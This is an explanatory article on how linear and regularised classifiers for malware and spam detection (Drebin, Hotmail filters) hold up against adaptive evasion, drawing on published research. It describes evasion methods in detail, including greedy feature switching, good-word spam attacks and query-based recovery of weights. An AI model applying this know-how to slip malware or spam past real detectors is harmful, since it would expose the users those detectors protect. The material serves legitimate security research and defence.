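# How linear and regularised classifiers for attack detection hold up against adaptive attackers

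## What is a linear attack detector, and what does an adaptive attacker do?

An attack detector is a program that sorts inputs, such as emails, phone apps or network requests, into malicious and benign. Many detectors check each input for a long list of features, such as a word in an email or a permission that an app requests. Each feature is worth a number of points, and the detector raises an alarm if the points for the features it finds add up to a high enough total. Because the total is a weighted sum of the features, this kind of program is called a linear classifier, or a linear detector when it is used to catch attacks.

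A linear detector is vulnerable because attackers can change the material it is meant to catch. For example, a spammer whose messages keep bouncing will reword them. How much this weakens the detector depends on how engineers set its weights, what the attacker knows, and which features the attacker can alter.

### The score and how training sets it

The detector first turns an input into a vector x of d numbers, one for each feature. It then computes the score

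f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It flags the input if f(x) is zero or more. A positive weight makes its feature count as evidence of an attack, and a negative weight makes it count as evidence of benign activity. Some authors leave out b and compare the sum with a threshold t, which amounts to setting b = −t. In geometric terms the inputs with a score of exactly zero form a flat surface, a hyperplane, with flagged inputs on one side and passed inputs on the other. The vector w points straight out from that surface.

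Engineers usually collect examples labelled malicious or benign and let a training method find w and b, rather than choosing the weights by hand. Naive Bayes, one such method, counts how often each feature occurs in each class. If a feature occurs in 20% of the malicious examples and 2% of the benign ones, its odds are about 12 times higher among the malicious examples, and its weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.5. The method is called "naive" because it treats features as independent within each class, so it counts two features that always occur together as two separate pieces of evidence.

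Logistic regression fits all the weights jointly. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the input is malicious, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance and a score of 2 means about 88%. Training finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. The linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the hyperplane that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, without estimating probabilities. It allows some examples on the wrong side when no hyperplane separates the classes cleanly.

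Logistic regression and the SVM both minimise a loss, a number that grows as the detector gets training examples wrong. Engineers usually add a penalty on the size of the weights. For the SVM, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write the whole objective as

½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a benign one. The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example that lies on the correct side with a score at least 1 away from the boundary, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The first term is the regularisation. It holds the weights down so that the detector does not fit accidents of the training sample, a failure known as overfitting. The constant C sets the balance, and a small C means strong regularisation.

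The penalty in that formula uses the squared L2 norm, but there are other ways to measure the size of a weight vector, and they push training towards different detectors:

- The L1 norm adds up absolute values: ‖w‖₁ = Σ|wₖ|. Penalising it drives many weights to exactly zero.
- The L2 norm is ordinary length: ‖w‖₂ = √(Σwₖ²). Penalising it shrinks large weights hardest but seldom makes any of them zero.
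- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value: ‖w‖∞ = max|wₖ|. Penalising it strongly tends to leave the weights all the same size, some positive and some negative.

For the weights 3, −4 and 0, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms are 7, 5 and 4. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) describes how each penalty affects the weights, and uses the same norms to measure how far an attacker has moved an input. When every feature is either present or absent, the L1 distance between the original and altered inputs is the number of features changed. Which penalty suits which attacker depends on dual norms, pairs in which one norm measures the change to the input and the other limits its effect on the score.

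### Drebin, a linear detector for Android apps

Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) is perhaps the detector that researchers in this field have attacked and repaired most. It examines an Android app without running it. It collects four sets of text strings from the manifest, the file in which every app declares its parts and needs: the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the intents it listens for (system messages such as "the phone has finished starting up"). It collects four more sets from the app's compiled code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions those calls actually use, calls often found in malware, and network addresses.

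Each distinct string is one feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The original evaluation had about 545,000 features, of which any one app contains only a tiny fraction. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains, and the weights come from a linear SVM. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the features that contributed most on average were a call to send a text message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84), the declaration of telephone hardware (0.57), a second, restricted call for sending text (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). Together these five add about 3.55 to the score.

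Drebin also shows why engineers still choose linear detectors when more flexible ones exist. Arp and colleagues trained the SVM on a dedicated machine and sent only the finished weights to the phone, a download of about 280 kilobytes. Checking an app then took 10 seconds on average on the phones and tablet they tried, and 750 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The download comes to about half a byte per feature, so most features can't have had a separately stored weight. In their later study of Drebin, Demontis and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most informative features, out of more than a million, without much loss of accuracy.

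Linear detectors are also attractive because people can read the result. The score is a sum, so its largest terms explain it, and Drebin turns those terms into sentences for the user, such as a statement that the app uses the camera. A malware author could use the same list to see which features give the app away. Linear classifiers suit other detection tasks for similar reasons of speed, memory and legibility. In their work on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues describe the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin as a linear classifier, and train their own linear SVMs on 200 words from email and on counts of 114 keywords in PDF files. An earlier Android detector by Peng and colleagues applied naive Bayes to the permissions an app requests.

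### Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector like this. The Drebin dataset contained 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been right about 96% of the time. The share of malware caught is also a poor measure on its own, because a detector with a low enough threshold catches all malware by flagging every app, including the benign ones.

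The usual remedy is to set the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of benign inputs, often 1%, and then report the share of attacks it flags. Arp and colleagues trained on a random two thirds of their apps, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. At a 1% false-positive rate, Drebin caught 94% of the malware, while three rival methods, including an SVM version of the permission detector, caught between 10% and 50%. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the setting. Arp and colleagues argued that it was, because the average American smartphone held only 41 apps in 2012. That still means one false alarm for every two or three phones, and the anti-virus scanners they compared had false-positive rates of at most 0.3%.

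This measure is convenient for studying attacks because the damage appears only as a fall in the detection rate. Disguising malware doesn't change benign apps, so the threshold and the false-positive rate stay the same.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

To say that a detector resists attack means nothing until someone specifies the attacker. The common practice is to do so under three headings.

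*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attackers' goals into attacks on a system's availability, on its integrity and on privacy. A flood of false alarms that makes a detector useless harms availability. Malware that passes as benign and spam that reaches the inbox both violate integrity. The attacker may need to get one particular file through to one particular victim, or may be content if any one of ten thousand files gets through.

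Attackers can pursue that second goal at two times. In a poisoning attack, they tamper with the training data so that the detector learns the wrong weights. In an evasion attack, they change the malicious input after training, when the weights are fixed. Arp and colleagues acknowledged both dangers for Drebin and suggested cleaning the training data and retraining often to limit them. The subject here is evasion.

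Attackers vary more in what they know. Some know nothing about the detector, and send malware unaltered or run it through a general-purpose disguising tool. Others know the features, the training data and every weight. In between, some attackers know which features the detector uses and have collected their own malicious and benign examples, called surrogate data. Demontis and colleagues distinguish two attacks of this intermediate kind on Drebin. In a mimicry attack, the attacker compares how often each feature occurs in the malicious and benign examples, then makes the malware statistically more like a benign app. An attacker who also knows the training method can train a surrogate, a stand-in detector whose weights approximate the real ones. Some attackers can also submit inputs to the real detector and see its outputs.

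The standard terms for full, partial and minimal knowledge are white-box, gray-box and black-box. Vassilev and colleagues call the black-box case the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. They class adaptive attacks, which take account of whatever defences the system has, as white-box. The term also has a broader sense, which is more useful for detectors. In this sense, an adaptive attacker is anyone who chooses changes in response to the detector, using its weights, a surrogate model or its outputs.

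Capability, the last heading, is where attack detectors differ most from the image classifiers that dominate research on adversarial inputs. Someone altering a photograph can raise or lower any pixel value, but a malware author has to keep the malware working, which rules out many changes. In their Drebin experiments, Demontis and colleagues let the attacker add any feature but remove only those that come from the code, because an app that drops a permission from its manifest loses the function that needed it. For PDF files, they allowed keyword counts to rise but never to fall. For spam, they let the attacker add or delete any word but limited the number of words changed, because the message must still make sense to its reader to sell anything.

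The attacker looks for the altered input x′ with the lowest score f(x′) among the permitted changes that stay within some distance of the original. The best attack depends on how that distance is measured. If each changed feature takes effort, as with words in an email, the L1 norm fits, and the best attack is sparse, changing a few features as much as necessary. If the attacker wants no single change to stand out, as with pixels, the L2 norm fits better, and the best attack is dense, with slight changes to many features.

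### Why random noise is a poor stand-in

Altering a linear detector's inputs at random and counting how many alarms remain is a badly misleading test. The shortest way across the boundary runs along w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. In a space of d dimensions, on average only about 1/√d of a random change's length lies along w, and the rest leaves the score unchanged. A random change must therefore be about √d times as long as one along w to have the same effect.

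Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a version of this in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They defined robustness to noise as the largest size at which random changes alter the classifier's answer no more than a set share of the time, 1% in their experiments. With that share, their theorem says this size is between roughly 0.3√d and 1.1√d times the size of the smallest chosen change that flips the answer, where d is the number of input dimensions. They also measured the ratio for a linear SVM that told handwritten 4s from 5s with a test error of 7%. On images scaled to length 1, the smallest chosen change averaged 0.08 in length, while random noise had to reach 0.97, nearly the length of the image. The ratio is about 12, within the theorem's range of about 9 to 30 for 784-pixel images.

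A later paper, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), extends the √d rule to other kinds of noise, but only if the weight vector is random, which a trained detector's weights are not. The rule also does not apply literally to Drebin, because its features are either present or absent and cannot shift slightly in every direction at once. A cruder version of the reasoning still holds, since changing a random feature will usually leave the score about the same if most features have little or no weight.

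Experiments on Drebin gave a similar result. When Demontis and colleagues ran malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code without targeting any detector, the detection rate at 1% false positives never fell below 90%. An attacker who knew the standard SVM's weights lowered its detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The comparison is loose, because the scrambled samples came from a separate malware collection and DexGuard's changes are not mathematically random, but DexGuard changed far more than two features of each app and lowered detection much less.

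An attacker can exploit this gap without knowing the exact direction of w. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses the intermediate case, where the attacker is limited to m random directions but can choose the best change within them. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the minimum. With a random 1% of the directions, that is only about ten times the minimum, however many features the detector has.

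## How little must an attacker change, and how much must it know?

The smallest change that gets an attack past a linear detector depends only on the attack's score and the detector's weights. An attacker who has both can calculate it by hand. Attackers who lack the weights can estimate them from public data or from the detector's outputs, and even rough estimates are useful.

### The smallest evading change

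Suppose a malicious input x has a score f(x) above zero, and the attacker adds a change δ to its features. The new score is

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

so the attacker needs w·δ to fall below −f(x). A change of a given size can move the score only so far:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* · ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, in whichever norm the attacker wants to keep small, and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. Some change always reaches this limit, so the smallest one that brings the score down to zero has size

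f(x) / ‖w‖*

The attacker must go very slightly further, because the detector still flags a score of exactly zero.

In their work on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues pair L1 with L∞ as dual norms, and L2 with itself. If the total amount of change matters (L1), changing feature k by one unit moves the score by |wₖ|, so the attacker should change only the feature with the largest absolute weight. If each feature may move by at most ε (L∞), the attacker should move every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score, which then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For ordinary length (L2), the formula gives the shortest route along w described earlier. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a small change is then enough whenever the score is small compared with the length of w.

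A made-up detector with ten features, detector A, shows the sizes involved. Its weights are

w = (2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, −2.4, −1.0, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1), with b = −1

An attack that has features 1 to 5 and none of the others scores 4.0 − 1 = 3.0. If the features can take any value, the smallest changes that bring this score to zero are:

| What the attacker keeps small | Divide 3.0 by | Smallest change |
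|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | largest absolute weight, 2.4 | 1.25, all on feature 6 |
| Length of the change (L2) | length of w, about 3.5 | about 0.86, spread in proportion to the weights |
| Largest single change (L∞) | sum of absolute weights, 8.0 | 0.375 on every feature |

The L∞ attack is the least conspicuous. It stops the alarm by lowering features 1 to 5 from 1 to just under 0.625 and raising features 6 to 10 from 0 to just over 0.375. The L1 attack raises feature 6 to 1.25, which is impossible if features must stay between 0 and 1. Under that limit, the attacker can raise feature 6 to 1, which leaves a score of 0.6, and then remove the 0.6 by lowering feature 1 by 0.3. This increases the total change only from 1.25 to 1.3.

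### Adding and removing whole features

Many detectors use features that are either present or absent, such as an app's permissions, so an attacker can only add or remove whole features. For such detectors, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker's problem as finding an input that evades detection while differing from the original in as few features as possible. The hardness of evasion, a measure of security, is the average of this minimum number of changes over all malicious samples.

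A greedy method finds the fewest changes needed to evade a linear detector. The attacker calculates how much each possible change would lower the score, then makes the changes in order, starting with the largest reduction, until the score is below zero. Adding an absent feature with weight −2.4 lowers the score by 2.4, and removing a present feature with weight 2.0 lowers it by 2.0. If an attacker on detector A can only add features, adding feature 6 brings the score from 3.0 to 0.6, and adding feature 7 brings it to −0.4. If the attacker can also remove features, the second change is to remove feature 1 instead, which brings the score to −1.4, so two changes are still needed.

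This is optimal because no set of k switches can lower the score by more than the k most useful switches do, so if those are not enough, no other set of k will be. The proof assumes that the attacker can make each switch without affecting other features, and that every switch takes the same effort. The first condition often fails in working software, since new code can bring several features with it. When switches take different amounts of effort, starting with the one that lowers the score most per unit of effort can take more effort than necessary. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 3 points, and one switch lowers it by 2 points for 1 unit of effort while another lowers it by 4 points for 3 units. The first lowers the score more per unit, but it leaves 1 point to remove, so the attacker has to make the second switch as well and uses 4 units when the second alone would have taken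 3.

The example also shows that an attack's success can depend on one or two features. An attacker who can only add features, and cannot add feature 7, fails against detector A. Adding the other four benign features lowers the score by 3.0, to zero, and the detector still flags a sample with that score.

### Why many small changes add up

In an L∞ attack, the change needed to each feature is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so it can be small when there are many features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this the core of their explanation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, of why image classifiers fail on slightly altered images. If n weights have an average absolute size of m, shifting every feature by ε in the right direction moves the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no single feature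 moves by more than ε.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which had an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down depending on which direction misled the model, raised the error rate to 99%. The shift is visible, but the paper argues that the test was fair because nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits.

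In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the unmodified image's score also grows with n. If a larger image has the same kind of pixels and weights, w·x increases in the same proportion as εmn, so the larger size gives the attacker no advantage. To check this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gave more than 50 times as many features, and trained a linear SVM on each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a change of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

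They also built a problem in which no small change works. Each image had 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The SVM ignored the left half and gave nearly equal weight to every pixel in the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, although the detector has 10,000 features.

The minimum-change formula shows when each side is right. The smallest shift is f(x)/‖w‖₁, so extra features help the attacker only if they increase the sum of absolute weights by a larger proportion than the score. In the enlarged digits, they increase both by the same proportion, but in a detector with many weak features, they may increase the sum more. Suppose detector A gained 1,000 features with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, whose contributions cancel out in ordinary inputs. The attack's score would still be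 3.0, but the sum of absolute weights would rise from 8 to 18, and the necessary shift would fall from 0.375 to 0.167.

The result also depends on the units. If an engineer records file size in kilobytes instead of bytes, the weight must be 1,000 times larger to give the same score, and a shift of 0.1 means about 100 bytes instead of a tenth of a byte. Comparing L∞ distances makes sense only if the features are scaled so that equal shifts are about equally easy to make or equally noticeable.

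When features are either present or absent, extra features help the attacker differently, by making it more likely that one has a large negative weight. A result about linear detectors does not establish why neural networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were unusually non-linear in the directions that fool them.

### Working from an imperfect copy

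An attacker who doesn't have the detector's weights can use a surrogate's weights, ŵ, and choose the permitted change that minimises ŵ·x′. In the Drebin study, Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows more about the detector can estimate its weights more reliably and so needs fewer changes.

The worse an attacker's estimate of the weights, the more it must change. Suppose it wants the shortest change (L2) and moves along its estimate ŵ, which is at an angle θ to the real weight vector w. Each unit of movement lowers the real score by ‖w‖ cos θ, so the attacker needs 1/cos θ times the minimum change. An error of 60 degrees, which would be a very poor copy, only doubles the change.

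For an L∞ attack, only the signs of the estimated weights matter, and sign errors on small weights weaken the attack only slightly. Suppose a surrogate for detector A gets the signs right for features 1, 2, 6 and 7 and wrong for the other six. The absolute weights add up to 6.4 for the features with correct signs and 1.6 for the rest, so the score falls by 4.8 for each unit of shift. If the features can take any value, the attacker then needs a shift of 0.625, compared with 0.375 when every sign is right. The greedy attack tolerates even more error, because it works as long as the surrogate ranks the right few features highest.

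An attack transfers if it is computed on one classifier and also works on another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two neural networks that read handwritten digits, one ordinary and one hardened by adversarial training. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacks computed on it and 40.9% of those computed on the hardened network. The hardened network misclassified 17.9% of the attacks computed on it and 19.6% of those computed on the ordinary network. These results are for neural networks rather than linear detectors, but spam filters provide a linear case.

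In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. Their data were Hotmail messages that volunteer users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 from the first days of that month. One filter used naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. Each had just under 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to labelling errors.

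To allow comparison between the filters, their weights were rescaled so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 is then enough to get half of the blocked spam through. The logistic regression filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. A single feature could therefore lower a typical blocked message's score by almost two thirds of the amount needed to get it past the logistic regression filter.

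Lowd and Meek first considered passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback from the filter, and estimated the number of words needed from the weights of the words on each list. They tried three ways to choose words:

- Random dictionary words were counterproductive. They made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words.
- The most frequent words in news articles, in written and spoken English and in old internet discussions helped a little, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them.
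- Words that are much more frequent in those texts than in a public archive of spam worked far better. The spammer needed 112 to 257 of them against naive Bayes, and 149 to 735 against logistic regression.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) concluded from this work that adding random or common words is ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. The third method is effective. It is a mimicry attack of the kind described earlier, and it is close to training a surrogate because naive Bayes sets its weights by nearly the same comparison of frequencies. With the filter's own training data and settings, a spammer could reproduce its weights exactly.

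The copy transferred imperfectly to the other training method. With news articles as the model of legitimate text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes, but logistic regression required 735. With the internet discussions, naive Bayes required 257 words and logistic regression 149. The best source for attacking one filter was the worst for attacking the other, and a spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which to use.

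### Learning from the detector's answers

Feedback from the detector removes much of this uncertainty. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied an attacker who submits inputs to a linear detector and sees only whether each one is flagged. They assumed that the attacker knows the features, has one input that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can submit any feature vector. Each change to a feature carries a penalty, and the attacker wants the version of the attack that passes with the lowest total penalty. Lowd and Meek asked whether the attacker can find that version, or something close to it, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For many other kinds of rule, this is impossible. For example, if a rule passes only two inputs and the attacker knows the one with the higher penalty, finding the other takes luck or an exhaustive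 search.

When features are continuous, an attacker can work out the relative weights of a linear detector by querying it. Starting from a flagged input, the attacker changes one feature at a time to match a benign input until the detector's answer flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so the attacker repeatedly halves the interval between its two values to find a point almost exactly on the decision boundary. The attacker then steps a known distance away from the boundary and checks how far each other feature must move to flip the answer. A feature with twice the weight must move half as far, so these distances give the relative weights.

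Once it has the weights, the attacker changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If all costs are equal, this is the L1 attack from the table above. Lowd and Meek proved that the attack's cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes, and each further reduction in ε takes only a few more queries.

This measuring method fails when features are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. A small weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the score very close to zero, and there may be too many combinations to try.

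However, an attacker can do well without knowing that. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a benign message and counts each difference from the desired spam as a change. It repeatedly tries to undo a change, or to replace two changes with one, and keeps the result if the message still passes the filter. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that every change counts equally.

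A counting argument shows that the method never stops with more than twice as many changes as the best attack. Suppose it did, and let m be the number of changes in the best attack. (Changes that the two attacks share can be ignored.) The best attack lowers the score enough to pass with m changes, so its most useful change must provide at least 1/m of the necessary fall. In the attacker's current message, undoing any single change would bring back the alarm. Setting one change aside therefore leaves enough others to form m pairs, which together provide less than the necessary fall, so the weakest pair provides less than 1/m of it. Replacing that pair with the best attack's most useful change would give a message that still passes with one fewer change, so the method would not have stopped.

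Lowd and Meek tested this method on the same Hotmail data, running it 1,000 times against each filter and letting the attacker use 23,000 common dictionary words. They compared the results with the greedy minimum. The attacks changed a median of 23 words to get the message past naive Bayes and 10 to get it past logistic regression. Half of the attacks changed at most about 17% more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50% more, while the method guarantees at most 100% more.

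The attacks took a median of 261,000 queries on naive Bayes and 119,000 on logistic regression. With only 1,000 common words to choose from, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000, but the number of changed words rose to 34 and 12. These figures exclude the 16% of attempts on naive Bayes and 28% on logistic regression in which the attacker never found two messages that differed in one word and that the filter classified differently. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could get around most of these failures by starting from other messages.

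The attacker does not need to reconstruct the weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to any classifier for which either the flagged inputs or the benign ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. This includes linear detectors, for which both sets are convex, and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour.

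Their method for a convex set of flagged inputs is simple if costs follow the L1 norm. The corners of the region that an attacker can reach at cost C are the changes of that cost that alter only one feature. With D features there are 2D corners, since each feature can go up or down. If the detector flags every corner, convexity means it also flags everything in between, so no attack of that cost can work. If it passes any corner, that change is a successful attack. The attacker then tries a higher cost after a failure or a lower one after a success, which quickly narrows the gap between the costs known to fail and those known to work.

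Suppose an attacker knows that the smallest change that evades the detector has a size between 1 and 1,000, and wants to get within 10% of it. Seven rounds of at most two queries per feature are enough, so a detector with 1,000 features requires at most 14,000 queries. A linear detector requires about half as many, because the attacker can tell from the benign example which direction to try for each feature. Nelson and colleagues also found a version that needs fewer queries than reconstructing the weights, and proved that in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features.

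When changes are measured by L2 distance, the paper finds that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features if the attacker knows only that the flagged set is convex. Its bound implies that getting within a factor of two of the smallest change that evades detection can take at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features. This doesn't protect linear detectors with continuous features, because an attacker can measure their weights one at a time and then calculate the L2 attack directly.

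### What secrecy buys the defender

A spammer wants a list of words that will disguise many messages, rather than the least-altered version of one. In their study of good words, Lowd and Meek also tested active attacks, which build such a list by querying the filter. The attacker finds a message that the filter only just flags and adds one word at a time. Any word that gets the message through must have a negative weight. A more thorough version also ranks the good words by checking which of them can outweigh a given spam word. The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

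| What the spammer uses | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Public texts only, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Queries, the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Queries, the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A spammer who couldn't see the weights or get any feedback therefore had to add about four times as many words as one with unlimited queries to get past naive Bayes, and about seventeen times as many to get past logistic regression. This helped the defender but did not stop the attack, since 150 words amount to a few extra paragraphs. Some systems can't keep their weights secret. Drebin, for example, sends them to every phone that runs it.

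A limit on queries is most useful where each query uses the attacker's resources or risks exposure. Lowd and Meek reasoned that 100,000 test messages would be worth sending to get 10 million through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. However, anyone can open a test account with a public email service, and the table shows that the first few thousand queries bring most of the benefit. Against logistic regression, they cut the list from 149 words to 20, and about 65,000 more cut it only to 9. A limit has to be tight to matter, because in more than 60% of the simpler attacks the spammer found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries.

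Returning only yes or no protects some detectors more than others. If detector A returned its score, an attacker who could submit any combination of features could learn b from one empty input and the ten weights from ten inputs with one feature each, for a total of 11 queries. With only yes or no, an attacker can still measure the weights of continuous features, but each weight takes a search instead of a single query. For features that are either present or absent, the attacker may not be able to find the exact weights, but can evade detection with at most twice the minimum change without them.

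Lowd and Meek expected deliberately unreliable answers to fail as a defence, though they did not test this. If the filter errs at random, the spammer can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If it errs more often near the boundary, the spammer may be able to locate the boundary from the errors. In both cases, the extra errors also harm legitimate users.

The theory of query attacks also assumes an attacker with more knowledge and control than most real attackers have. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may know only some of the features, may see the classifier's answers only in part or with errors, and has to submit real emails or files instead of arbitrary feature vectors. Producing a real email or file with chosen features is often hard. Their queries also start from the attack itself, which makes it easier for a watchful defender to guess the attacker's aim.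 These obstacles make an attack harder by an amount that the theorems don't measure, so the query counts above are best read as estimates for a well-placed attacker.

In Lowd and Meek's tests, retraining the spam filters worked better than keeping them secret. They added good words to each spam message one at a time until it passed, up to 100 words. With the strongest words, this cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. After they retrained the filters on several thousand messages that included disguised spam, both again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They called these experiments preliminary, and did not report searching for new good words to use against the retrained filters. Retraining helps only if the defender can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

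Lowd and Meek also tried making the weights smaller by training a second logistic regression filter with a tighter prior, which is equivalent to a stronger L2 penalty. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. The new filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes, and they expected that tightening the prior further would reduce accuracy when nobody was attacking.

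## Does regularisation make a linear detector harder to evade?

Regularisation can make a linear detector harder to evade, but only if the penalty matches the kind of change the attacker can make. A penalty that doubles the number of words a spammer has to change may do nothing against an attacker who can shift every feature slightly. The smallest change that evades detection has size f(x)/‖w‖*, where f(x) is the attack's score and ‖w‖* is the norm of the weights dual to the one that measures the change. A penalty limits one norm of the weights, so it increases the necessary change only if it also reduces ‖w‖* by a larger proportion than it reduces f(x).

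### One attack on three detectors

The dual norm of w is the largest score change an attacker can get per unit of effort. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms are all Lp norms, defined as (Σ|xₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with L∞ as the limit as p goes to infinity. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other.

Detector A, from the earlier examples, has two large weights and eight smaller ones. Two more made-up detectors with the same ten features show the effect of spreading the weights differently. Detector B has a weight of 0.8 on each of features 1 to 5 and −0.8 on each of features 6 to 10, with b = −1. Detector C uses only features 1 and 6, with w₁ = 3.5, w₆ = −3.2 and b = −0.5. A strong L∞ penalty tends to produce weights like B's, and a strong L1 penalty tends to produce weights like C's. The attack again has features 1 to 5 and none of the others, and all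 three detectors score it 3.0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute weight (L∞) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Length of w (L2) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Whole features the attacker must switch | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Shortest change (L2) | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Shift needed on every feature (L∞) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.448 |

B is the hardest to evade when the attacker switches whole features. Each switch lowers its score by only 0.8, so the attacker needs four switches, whereas removing feature 1 or adding feature 6 is enough to evade C. If the attacker instead shifts every feature by the same small amount, C is the hardest to evade, because eight of the ten shifts don't affect its score. B is then no harder to evade than A, because their absolute weights have the same sum.

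Any claim that one of these detectors is the most robust must therefore specify the attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes the norm and the size of the permitted change in its definition of robustness.

### How an attack budget becomes a penalty

A defender can build the attacker into the training objective. Suppose the attacker may change every training example by up to ε, in whichever norm measures effort. An example's margin is y f(x), the score with its sign reversed for benign examples, so a positive margin means a correct answer. A change δ alters the margin by y w·δ, and the most harmful permitted change lowers it by ε‖w‖*. The hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks, so the largest loss the attacker can cause on that example is

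max(0, 1 − y f(x) + ε‖w‖*)

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent result for any convex loss that never increases with the margin, such as the logistic loss. An engineer can therefore train a linear detector against worst-case attacks without simulating any, by putting ε‖w‖* inside the loss and minimising the sum over the training examples.

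Because the penalty is inside, it affects only examples that have no margin to spare. If the attacker can shift every feature by 0.1, the attack scoring 3.0 causes no loss on A, B or C, because its margin stays above 1 on all three. Larger budgets separate them:

| Attacker's budget | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole feature switched (L1, ε = 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Every feature shifted by 0.3 (L∞) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

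On this example, training against single switches favours B and training against uniform shifts favours C.

Ordinary regularisation puts the penalty outside the loss:

c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The regularisation penalty depends only on the weights, so it stays just as large even when every example has a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed this out for the L1 penalty and concluded that it overestimates the damage an attacker can do.

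The outside penalty corresponds exactly to an attacker with a different kind of budget. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that minimising the regularised objective above is the same problem as minimising the worst total hinge loss an attacker can cause with a total budget c for the whole training set. The attacker may spread this budget over many examples or use it all on one.

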